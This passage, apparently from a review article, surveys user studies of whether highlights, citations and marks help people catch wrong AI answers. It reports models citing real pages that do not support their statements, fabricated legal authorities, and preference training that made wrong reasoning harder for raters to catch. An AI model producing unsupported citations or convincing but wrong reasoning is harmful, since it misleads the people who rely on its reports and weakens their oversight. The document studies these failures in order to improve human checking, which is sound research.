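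The smaller studies found that pointers save time, but they were too small to rule out an improvement in judgment. Changes in time are easier to detect in a small sample than changes in accuracy, because each check is timed in seconds but scored only as right or wrong. With 56 checks in each condition, Zhang and colleagues' study had a margin of error of about 15 points on the difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a gain as large as the 12 points that Nguyen and colleagues found with 92 students.

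## Do pointers help when the AI's judgment is wrong?

The marks in PageGuide helped students both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A year earlier, the same laboratory at Auburn University had tested a different kind of mark and found that people checked faster but caught far fewer errors. It matters which result is typical, because the main reason to check is to catch errors.

### Highlights inside the AI's reasoning

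Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (*HoT*, 2025) tested highlights on a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. They prompted the model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then to put matching tags in its reasoning wherever it used one. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see that a number in the second step is the same number as in the question.

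In the experiment, 63 students each judged ten answers from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some questions were arithmetic word problems, and others asked for a fact or a count from a passage of text. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or look anything up.

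| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, students caught wrong answers only slightly more often than chance. An experiment that used only right answers would have made the highlights look successful. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), for example, citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate, but citations would have the same effect if they simply made people more trusting.

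Highlights can mislead even when they are correct, as one of the wrong answers that students accepted shows. The problem asked how much money was missing for a music festival that costs 420, if a youth club will pay a fifth of that and the organiser has 90. The model worked out the club's share (84) but then subtracted only the 90, which gave 330 instead of 246. The highlights showed that the model had copied the numbers accurately, but a reader could have confirmed each one without testing the step that failed. In the same way, an AI system could highlight the right notice period and the right date in the lawyer's contract, then miscount the days.

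### What the missed errors cost

Highlights helped by 5.7 points on right answers and hurt by 17.4 points on wrong ones, so their effect on total accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *a*, they raise total accuracy only when

5.7 × *a* > 17.4 × (1 − *a*)

which means that the AI must be right more than about 75% of the time. In the experiment it was right half the time, and the students' total accuracy was about six points lower with highlights.

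Nguyen and colleagues argue that models usually do better than that. They combined the students' results with the models' scores on 17 benchmarks and estimated that highlights would raise total accuracy by about three points on average. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models got right 47% to 72% of the time, the same method gives a loss of about two points. Some of the estimated gain comes from the models answering slightly more accurately when they wrote highlights, rather than from people checking the answers.

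Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, so 1,000 answers include 50 errors. At the students' rates, the results would be as follows.

| | Errors missed (of 50) | Right answers rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything unread | 50 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Check without highlights | 14 | 201 | 78.5% |
| Check with highlights | 23 | 147 | 83.0% |

Over the 1,000 checks, highlights let through about nine more errors and prevent about 54 false rejections. They therefore do more harm than good if a missed error is more than about six times as bad as a false rejection. If each false rejection wastes a quarter of an hour of the lawyer's time, that limit is equivalent to losing about an hour and a half. The highlights also save about four hours in total, which raises the limit to roughly two hours. Few mistakes about when a client can leave a contract do so little harm.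 The limit rises as the AI improves, to about 32 false rejections at 99% accuracy (ignoring the time saved), because the AI then gives many more right answers for each wrong one, so highlights prevent more false rejections for each extra error they let through.

The first row of the table makes the case for highlights look even weaker, because accepting everything unread is better than either kind of check when missed errors do little harm. Leaving time aside, checking with highlights is the best of the three options only if a missed error is between about 5.4 and 6.2 times as bad as a false rejection. Below that range, it is better not to check, and above it, it is better to check without highlights. Counting the lawyer's time moves the range to between 7.3 and 8.1, which is still narrow.

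These calculations assume that people's rates stay the same when only one answer in twenty is wrong. They would probably miss a larger share of the errors, with or without highlights, as people do when they search for rare cancers.

### Readier to accept, or worse at judging?

The students with highlights accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers. The group averages suggest that they were both readier to accept answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.39 to 1.14, while the criterion c rises from 0.11 to 0.45, a shift towards acceptance. If only the readiness to accept had changed, students who rejected 15.5% of the right answers should still have rejected about 65% of the wrong ones, but they rejected 55%. On these figures, a little under half of the 17-point drop in wrong answers rejected comes from greater readiness to accept,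 and the rest from poorer discrimination.

That split is uncertain. Each student judged only about five right and five wrong answers, and individual scores typically varied by 20 to 30 points around the group averages. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error is around 13 points for the loss on wrong answers and 12 for the gain on right ones. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain could easily be. The margin on the change in d′ is about 0.6, more than twice the change, and both values again come from group averages. The evidence for the shift towards acceptance is stronger.

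The scoring is another reason to doubt the gain on right answers. When students ran out of time, the researchers counted the answer as rejected, which raises a group's score on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. If that happened on an extra 7% of their answers, it would account for the whole apparent gain from highlights on right answers, but only about two of the 17 points lost on wrong ones. If highlights brought no real gain on right answers, they would lower total accuracy however good the AI was.

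### Why a later tool caught more errors

A third experiment, by an overlapping team, helps narrow down the explanation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 undergraduates AI solutions to school maths problems and asked them to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. Some read plain text, and others used one of three interactive displays. The display closest to the earlier highlights gave each quantity the same colour in the problem and in the solution, summarised the given facts and showed one step at a time. Students who used it were right 80.6% of the time, compared with 73.5% for plain text. Students who saw the solution drawn as a diagram did best, at 85.6%.

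Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. A group could therefore have scored higher just by being more suspicious. But students with coloured steps also named the faulty step more often (79.3% of the time, against 66.1% with plain text), which suspicion cannot easily explain. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for accuracy, locating errors and time. This looks like a copying mistake, although their comparisons between individual displays differ across the three measures.

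The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Highlighted reasoning | Coloured steps | PageGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the marks lead | The question, as the model repeated it | The problem, beside the solution | The web page or a screenshot |
| Time limit | Two minutes | None | Three minutes |
| Answers that were wrong | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| What people had to do | Accept or reject | Accept or reject, and name the faulty step | Accept or reject |
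| Effect on wrong answers | 17 points fewer caught | 13 points more located | 10 points more caught |

One possible reason for PageGuide's better result is that its marks lead to an outside source. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the earlier highlights stayed within the model's response, so readers of a web page would still have had to find the evidence on it. The closest test is the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people caught about twice as many wrong answers with passages from the source article as with an AI's explanation. But the passages were neutral and the explanation argued for the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the same marks moved from the AI's reasoning to the source. The coloured steps helped students find errors without any outside source, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, that marks help only when they lead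 to one.

An outside source also helps only people who look at it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which rates of hovering over or clicking references stayed below 25% for every chatbot, yet people were generally satisfied with the answers. PageGuide partly avoids this problem by putting its marks on the page people are reading.

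The time limit is a weaker explanation. Students who read solutions without highlights averaged 65 seconds per solution with no limit and 62 seconds with a two-minute limit. Some students may still have needed more than two minutes, and none of the three experiments compared the same marks with and without a limit.

The task may matter more. If an AI gives the wrong closing time for a sports centre, a mark on the timetable lets the reader see the mistake, but a mark on the cost of a festival can't show that a subtraction is missing. Asking students to name the faulty step may also have helped, by making them examine the steps instead of just matching the numbers. Both ideas fit the results, but neither has been tested directly. A test of the first would use the same highlights on look-up questions and calculations, and a test of the second would compare results with and without the request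 to name a step.

### When people know that the AI is usually right

Half of the answers in the highlight experiment were wrong, but people who use AI at work generally expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this expectation affects people's checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

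In one of their two studies, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the AI, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions. For each question, people estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate.

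On average, people's research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of the study, in which each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. After about 16 hours of research each, people with no further help were right 74% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying GPT-4.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument. The students who saw highlighted reasoning may have made a similar mistake. A wrong answer can rest on many true statements, and someone who looks them up will mostly find them true. However, web pages on the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also mislead people who never see its answer. The ten people who worked without the AI were right 73% of the time, but ten is too few to settle this.

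Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The list is a looser kind of pointer because it suggests what to look up instead of marking a passage. It did not help. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and in the first wave they did significantly worse than people without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a non-expert.

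Showing people arguments for both answers was more promising. In the other study, 192 online workers discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the workers first read an argument for each possible answer. By the end, these workers had typically tripled the odds they gave to GPT-3.5's answer, while the others had multiplied them by five. The workers who read the arguments were not significantly more accurate overall (73%, against 69%), but they were right more often when GPT-3.5 was wrong. That second result came from an unplanned analysis, though it fits what Le and colleagues found with house prices, where people made better decisions when they saw the evidence for every option.

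Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded by answering from their own knowledge when they had it and copying the chatbot when they didn't. That works only while people know things that the AI doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

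### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability, which is how well the reasoning shown with an answer lets a reader work out whether the answer is right. A justification that only makes readers more trusting does not score higher.

The method starts by recording whether a rater judges each answer correctly without seeing the reasoning. It then sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether the rater was right. Within each group, *v* is the share of answers that a rater judges correctly with the reasoning. The final score is the average of the four shares:

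*v*(bal) = ¼ × [ *v*(wrong, missed) + *v*(wrong, caught) + *v*(right, rejected) + *v*(right, accepted) ]

Someone who accepts everything scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, so their final score is 0.5 even if the AI is right 90% of the time. Someone who ignores the reasoning and repeats their first judgment also scores 0.5. A person scores above 0.5 only if the reasoning corrects their mistakes at a higher rate than it creates new ones. Although the highlight experiment balanced right and wrong answers, it can't provide this score because it didn't record how students judged each answer without any reasoning. A version that recorded those judgments could show whether highlights hid errors that students would have caught from the answer alone.

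Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge AI answers to competition-level maths problems, with and without the AI's reasoning. The students judged 83.6% correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the reasoning. With about 150 judgments per condition, the margin of error is around nine points, so the reasoning may have made no difference. These students could work through much of the maths themselves. AI raters that had to judge immediately, without working through the problem, improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the reasoning. Reasoning seems to help most when readers could not have done the task alone, but those readers may also be the least able to notice a subtle mistake.

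The remaining results come from three small AI models acting as raters, which agreed moderately with the students (κ of about 0.5). Across seven models and five benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because raters caught fewer of their errors. On arithmetic problems, training one model on preferences between pairs of responses also reduced the share of its hardest errors that raters caught, from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such training makes wrong reasoning more fluent and so more convincing. If people react the same way, a more accurate AI would leave fewer errors among the 1,000 answers, but each one would be harder to catch.

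On school arithmetic, attempts to make the reasoning easier to read lowered the score for every model tested, whether the rewrite used numbered steps, more formal language or simpler language. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that clearer displays help, but their readers were people, and their displays linked each step to the problem.

Adding outside information worked better. For maths, a model compared the solution with several alternatives and rewrote the reasoning to point out disagreements, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. That method did not work reliably for factual questions. For those, the score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten reasoning flagged the doubtful ones. Both results fit the idea that readers catch more errors when they see something that can contradict the answer. But the rewritten reasoning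 also contained warnings, so the raters may have responded to those without weighing the evidence behind them.

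## What happens when the pointer itself is wrong or incomplete?

A pointer can expose a wrong answer only if it leads to the right part of the source. So far, the lawyer's highlight has been accurate but incomplete. Systems also highlight irrelevant text, quote clauses that don't exist, and cite real clauses that don't support the answer. Software can catch a few of these failures before the lawyer sees them.

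### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Example in the lawyer's contract | Would a search for the exact words catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant mark | A highlight on the clause about where to send notices | No, because the words are in the contract |
| Missing mark | A highlight on the termination clause but none on the amendment | No, because there are no words to search for |
| Misplaced mark | The AI relied on the termination clause, but the highlight covers the renewal clause below it | Sometimes |
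| Invented quotation | A right to leave "at any time" that appears nowhere in the contract | Usually |
| Real quotation without support | A clause that lets only the other party leave | No |

A search for the exact words, or string match, is the easiest automatic test of a pointer to run, and it works best at catching invented evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting legal authorities that an AI system had made up. A string match needs a document to search, so in a case like that the first warning is that nobody can find the document.

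Searching the source for a quotation is an imperfect test, even for catching invented quotations. A scanned contract may split words across lines or turn an "l" into a "1", and a strict search will then reject a genuine quotation. A looser search that accepts any passage with 95% of the same words will accept those quotations, but it will also accept a twenty-word clause from which the AI has dropped the word "not".

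Software can detect a misplaced highlight if the system stored the intended words, by comparing them with the words under the highlight. If the system stored only the words and has to search for their position, standard wording can match more than one passage. For example, "Upon two weeks written notice" may occur in a clause about ending the contract and in another about replacing a subcontractor. The basketball summaries had the same problem when the links came from searching the table for a matching number. A box on an image, or a link to a web page without a quotation, can't be checked this way because there are no stored words to compare.

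Matching a quotation against the source shows only that the words appear there. The quotation may still come from a clause about the wrong party, or leave out an exception that follows it, such as "except during the first two years". To catch these errors, a person or another AI system has to read the clause and its surroundings and decide what they mean, which is the work the pointer was supposed to reduce.

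### A box in the wrong place

Few experiments have varied the quality of the highlights. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) noted that no earlier study of crowd classification, in which online workers sort texts into categories, had considered how good the highlights were or how much text they covered. It describes a 2016 study in which automatic highlights on the relevant paragraphs saved workers time when annotating privacy policies but didn't change their average accuracy. That could mean that the highlights had no effect on accuracy, or that good ones helped and bad ones hurt.

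Müller and colleagues separated the two in two experiments on chocolate moulds, each with 30 people. Participants had five seconds to judge whether a photographed mould of 81 bars contained a faulty one, and no mould had more than one. Before each photograph appeared, a simulated AI labelled it "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes by hand, so they could fix the rate of each kind of error.

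The second experiment used only small fractures, the hardest faults to see.

| What the AI did | Share of images | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes | Seconds without boxes | Seconds with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and boxed it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Correctly said "okay" | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Said "faulty" but boxed the wrong bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
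| Said "okay" and missed a fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Said "faulty" and boxed an intact mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Misplaced boxes increased errors the most, by 25 percentage points. In the first experiment, which used easier faults, they increased errors by 10 points (from 17.2% to 27.4%). None of the changes for missed faults or false alarms was statistically significant.

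Misplaced boxes did damage through under-reliance, not blind trust. The AI's verdict on those images was right, so anyone who simply repeated "faulty" would have scored 100%. Instead, people looked in the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the AI was wrong. Eye tracking showed that with a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box, and their eyes landed on the fault in 54% of images instead of 75%.

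The same shortcut worked on false alarms. People found an intact bar in the box and answered "okay" a second faster than without the box, and at least as accurately. An empty box could mean either that the fault was somewhere else or that there was no fault, and people mostly acted as if there was none. In this experiment misplaced boxes and false alarms were equally common, so there was a 50% chance that an empty box came with a fault somewhere else. That was a good reason to keep looking, but the researchers hadn't told anyone how often the system made either mistake.

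When the AI missed a fault, it said "okay" and drew no box in either half of the experiment, so people saw the same thing both times. The comparison therefore shows only that getting used to boxes elsewhere didn't make people much more trusting when there was none, not that a missing box is harmless. With boxes available, people got 51% of the missed faults wrong, nearly as many as the 54% with a misplaced box. Many of these errors also occurred in the half without boxes, where people overlooked about 32% of faults after a correct "faulty" and 43% after a mistaken "okay", so the verdict alone seems to account for about ten points.

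The boxes still cut the total error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correctly boxed faults were nearly five times as common as misplaced boxes. At the rates in the table, people would miss more faults with boxes than without only if more than about 55% of the boxes on faulty moulds were in the wrong place. A designer who looked only at the total error rate would have had little reason to fix the misplaced boxes.

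The same problem arises for the lawyer if the AI correctly answers "yes" but highlights the renewal clause. The lawyer finds nothing there about early exit and may wrongly tell the client that the contract doesn't allow it. But the lawyer has more than five seconds and, unlike someone shown an intact chocolate bar, has a clue about where to look, because a termination clause may be near the renewal clause.

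### Evidence that stops short of the answer

A missing mark is harder to study in text, because the reader has to notice that something isn't there. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) did this with questions that take two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI, a small BERT model, answered Alicia Vikander. The paragraph about the film shows that she was in it but not that she is Swedish, so a reader who sees only that paragraph can't tell that the answer is wrong.

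The researchers analysed responses from 95 online participants in four groups, who each judged ten answers, seven right and three wrong. One group saw only the paragraph that contained the AI's answer. Another also saw the second paragraph, which supplied the missing fact. A third group saw a second paragraph that was useful for about half of the questions and only shared the topic for the rest.

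| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two paragraphs needed | 89% | 61% | 73% |
| Both paragraphs | 88% | 47% | 77% |
| One of the two, plus an irrelevant one | 74% | 60% | 65% |

Leaving out half of the evidence made people accept wrong answers 14 percentage points more often. It didn't change how often they accepted right answers, even though they couldn't confirm them. One participant noticed that an article covered only one of the two games in the question, but accepted the AI's answer because the AI was usually right. With three in ten answers wrong, that was a reasonable bet, but the same reasoning can lead a lawyer to approve a "yes" based on one clause.

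The irrelevant paragraph did a different kind of harm. People in the first and last rows had the same useful information, but those who also got an irrelevant paragraph accepted right answers 15 percentage points less often, and wrong answers about as often. Apparently they read the extra paragraph as the AI's best evidence, found that it proved nothing, and doubted the answer. Irons and colleagues suspected something similar of people who rejected correct answers that their three passages didn't confirm. The comparison is imperfect because people in the last row also saw useful paragraphs on other questions and may have come to expect them. But the same people accepted 93% of right answers when the second paragraph was useful, which was 19 points more than when it was irrelevant, a statistically significant difference.

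A fourth group got both paragraphs with the key sentences highlighted. They accepted 46% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% for readers who got both paragraphs without highlights. Two paragraphs take little time to search, so even good highlights could save readers little effort. The 47% is more worrying, because those readers had all the evidence they needed. They were also more confident in their mistaken judgments than people who had seen only half of the evidence (3.89 against 3.55 on a five-point scale), though that difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set to account for multiple tests.

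Misplaced marks increased errors the most, by 25 points in the harder chocolate experiment, compared with 14 to 19 points for missing and irrelevant evidence in text. The ranking is probably different for the lawyer. Misplaced and irrelevant marks led people to reject correct AI judgments, but these marks are visible. A lawyer who finds a renewal clause under the highlight knows that something is wrong and can take some time to search the contract. A missing mark led people to accept wrong answers, and it looks the same as having nothing to mark. In a factory, rejecting a correct judgment that a bar is faulty lets the bar through, so misplaced boxes are the most serious problem there.

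### How often pointers fail now

In the experiments, researchers chose the error rates. For real systems, the broadest recent figures come from *Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026). They had 14 models, the newest from late 2025 and early 2026, search the web and write research reports with links. A program paired each statement with the page it cited, and another AI judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the statement.

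| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

By these figures, the typical failure is now a real page on the right subject that doesn't support the statement, rather than a dead link or a made-up page. This is the failure a quick glance is least likely to reveal, and a string match can't detect it.

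Cited pages supported fewer of the models' statements when the models searched longer. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, the cited pages supported 79% of its statements. With ten uses the figure was 46%, and with 150 it was 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% with two uses to 58% with 150. More than nine in ten links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages as they collect more.

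Several choices in the method lower the support figures. The judge had to fail a statement if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A link at the end of a passage counted as a citation for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link may not have been meant to support. The relevance judge read at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the same limit applied to the support judge, evidence further down would have counted as absent. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. The paper mentions 130 queries, but each model may have answered only 30, since every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth. The ranking of individual models is therefore shaky. But these choices don't easily explain the gap between relevance and support, because it is wide and consistent across models.

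Pointers into an agent's own record do better. Zhang and colleagues tested the part of their tool that selects evidence, which ran on GPT-5.4, against their own labels for the 96 web tasks, which marked 211 pages as necessary for checking the answers. The tool selected 227 pages, including about 182 of the necessary ones (80% precision, 86% recall). It missed about 29 necessary pages and added about 45 that weren't needed. Of the 532 snippets it highlighted on the selected pages, 84% were visible on the page and relevant to the agent's answer.

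These scores are good for a single mark, but a reviewer checks whole tasks. With 86 invalid snippets across 96 tasks, the reviewer would see an average of almost one per task. The 29 missed pages could affect up to 30% of the tasks, if each page belongs to a different task. Nobody measured how many relevant snippets the tool overlooked on the pages it selected.

Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake. Sometimes the tool chose a page that was related to the task but hadn't contributed to the answer. Sometimes the model confused its own reasoning with page content and produced a snippet that wasn't on the page, which a string match could often have caught. A valid snippet only had to be relevant to the answer, even if the answer was wrong, and the agents behind these records had solved only about 40% of the tasks in the full benchmarks, so much of the valid evidence belonged to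 wrong answers. Such evidence can still help a reviewer who looks at it, because a highlight on the wrong city, for example, exposes the error.

### Whether people open the source

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans factual questions with two possible answers. They chose questions to which fewer than half of the people in a pilot had known the right answer. An AI called "Theta" answered each question and was wrong half of the time. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. All the sources were real and relevant.

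| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources and explanation | 80% | 77% |

Without help, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible. With sources, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. How often they agreed with the AI overall hardly changed, so sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations instead made people accept more answers of both kinds.

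Most people got this benefit with little checking. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source, and people opened at least one in only 26% of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but left them closed and about 20% when there were none. Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. People who click may also be more careful, so reading may not explain the whole 13-point difference between opening sources and leaving them closed.

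They also overlooked contradictions they could have spotted without leaving the page. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. A real quotation that doesn't support its claim would be hardly any easier to spot than these contradictions.

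People also seem to open sources more often when someone is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered similar questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud to the researchers, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. Trials of pointers with an observer in the room may well overstate how much people check when alone.

The 26% looks low next to the figures for research reports. Suppose a report contains 40 cited statements and the sources support half of them. A reader who opens a quarter of the links at random will check about five of the 20 unsupported statements and miss the other 15.

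### Citations as a reason to trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how citations affect readers who don't open them. In it, 303 people asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over them. For some people the addresses came from a search on the answer, while for others they came from a different participant's questions and so were unrelated to the topic.

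Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 and that making them random lowered it by 0.27. The net effect of random citations is therefore only about 0.13, which is less than the margin of error on either estimate, so the researchers' conclusion that even random citations raise trust is doubtful. The margins of error are also too narrow, because the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent when they came from 303 people.

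The loss of trust from random citations is just as uncertain, because participants checked only 9.8% of the answers with citations, even counting a pass of the mouse as a check. Unchecked, a random citation looks identical to a valid one. For those checks to lower average trust by 0.27 points, each would have had to lower the answer's rating by nearly three points. But the answers whose random citations were checked had an average rating of 7.55, less than a point below the average for cited answers. The rest of the drop probably arose because the people who happened to get random citations were a little less trusting to begin with.

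The firmer result is therefore that a bracketed citation number raised trust somewhat, even though nine times out of ten people didn't check the citation. Those who checked and found a random citation didn't trust the AI's later answers noticeably less. People who checked gave lower ratings overall, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Sources also made people more confident in the experiment on Theta, even though they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers there. On wrong answers without an explanation, average confidence in the final answer rose from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when sources were present. Ding and colleagues didn't score whether GPT-4's answers were correct, so they can't say whether the added trust led to mistakes. Kim and colleagues did score the answers but used only real, relevant sources, and they warn that junk sources might make things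 worse by making the answer seem more credible. Their sources tended to be accurate even when Theta was wrong, so opening one could expose the mistake, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. A page that doesn't mention the point at all, which also counted as a failure in the figures for research reports, gives a reader less help in spotting a mistake.

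### Scrutiny in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, most chatbot answers don't include a link that people can open. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 replies to chatbots in two public collections of conversations, one that users had shared online and one from people who had agreed to have their chats recorded. They looked at what each answer offered as support, and had an AI classify what the user wrote next. In the 368,644 cases where the answer contained something to check and the user engaged with it, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

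That gap is partly due to measurement problems. In a small audit, about a third of the supposed appeals to authority were misclassified. The collections have also lost some of the links. Perplexity attached between five and ten sources to its answers in the experiment on Theta, yet only 0.5% of its answers in these records include a web address. Even so, answers commonly include a phrase like "according to official guidance" with no guidance attached. Such a phrase can persuade readers as a citation would, but it gives them no source to check.

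In 28.7% of those cases, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. They did so somewhat more often when the answer included links, which is weak evidence that links don't discourage questions. The evidence is weak because a chatbot may add links when the user is already sceptical. The records also don't show who clicked on a link, so a user who opened the source, read it and moved on is counted as having accepted the answer.

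The questioning was spread very unevenly across conversations. Among those with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a questioning rate of 71% or more. Conversations that began with a technical problem were nearly three times as likely to be in that tenth as those about writing, perhaps because users can see that an answer was wrong when the code doesn't run. Participants in the experiment on Theta also varied widely. Of the 308, 45 opened a source every time they had the chance, and more than four times as many never opened one.

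## Should the marks show support, contradiction or likely error?

Even people who open every source usually see only evidence that supports the AI's answer. This may encourage them to agree with it, because a system that searches for support will often find some for a wrong answer too. For example, a lawyer who sees only supporting sources has little reason to look for an amendment.

How far a support mark should persuade the lawyer depends on how often wrong answers get one:

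odds of a right answer, given a mark = prior odds × *P*(mark | right) / *P*(mark | wrong)

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and highlights a supporting clause for 95% of its right answers. If it highlights one for only 20% of its wrong answers, a highlight raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 95%. If it highlights one for 90% of its wrong answers, the chance rises only to 81%.

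A system could instead mark contradictions, meaning source material that counts against the answer, such as the amendment, or it could mark likely errors in the answer itself. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes two tools that mark likely errors. InkSync highlights text that seems to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it, and GenAudit marks errors and suggests corrections.

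### Marking what contradicts the answer

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested contradiction marks with 30 people recruited online. Each person read 15 short answers beside the documents the answers cited, and decided for each of 35 sentences whether to include it as written. The documents contained only supporting evidence for 15 of the sentences, and evidence on both sides for the other 20. For those 20, the researchers counted "do not include" as the right decision because using the sentence would ignore the conflict.

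Each participant judged about a third of the answers under each of three conditions. One condition had no marks. In another, clicking a sentence highlighted its supporting evidence in green. In the third, clicking also highlighted any contradicting evidence in red.

| Marks | Conflicted sentences rejected | Other sentences accepted | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 73.0% | 114 |
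| Support only | 23.4% | 77.6% | 91 |
| Support and contradiction | 51.9% | 85.8% | 117 |

Adding red marks to green ones more than doubled the share of conflicted sentences that people rejected. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance as their main test, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). With 30 people, the size of the gain is less certain and could plausibly be from about 15 to 42 percentage points.

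Chu and colleagues also suggest that support marks create a "false-completeness bias", in which readers mistake the highlighted evidence for all the evidence. Their results don't establish this. People rejected conflicted sentences 4.5 points less often with support marks than with no marks, but the margin of error is about ten points.

The study was also unlikely to detect such a bias, because people could barely spot conflicts without marks. They rejected 27.9% of the conflicted sentences and 27.0% of the others, a d′ of about 0.03. With support marks, the rates were 23.4% and 22.4%, and d′ was the same. If the support marks had any effect, they made people slightly more willing to accept every sentence. With contradiction marks, d′ rose to about 1.1.

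The green marks could not have helped much either. Every sentence had supporting evidence, including the conflicted ones, so the presence of a green mark did not indicate the right decision. Support marks should help more when an AI invents a claim, because the source then has nothing to highlight.

### When the mark nearly gives the answer away

All the marks in the study came from human annotation, so the results estimate the benefit of nearly perfect pointers. The same annotation determined the right decisions, so a person could have scored 100% without reading anything by rejecting exactly the sentences with red marks.

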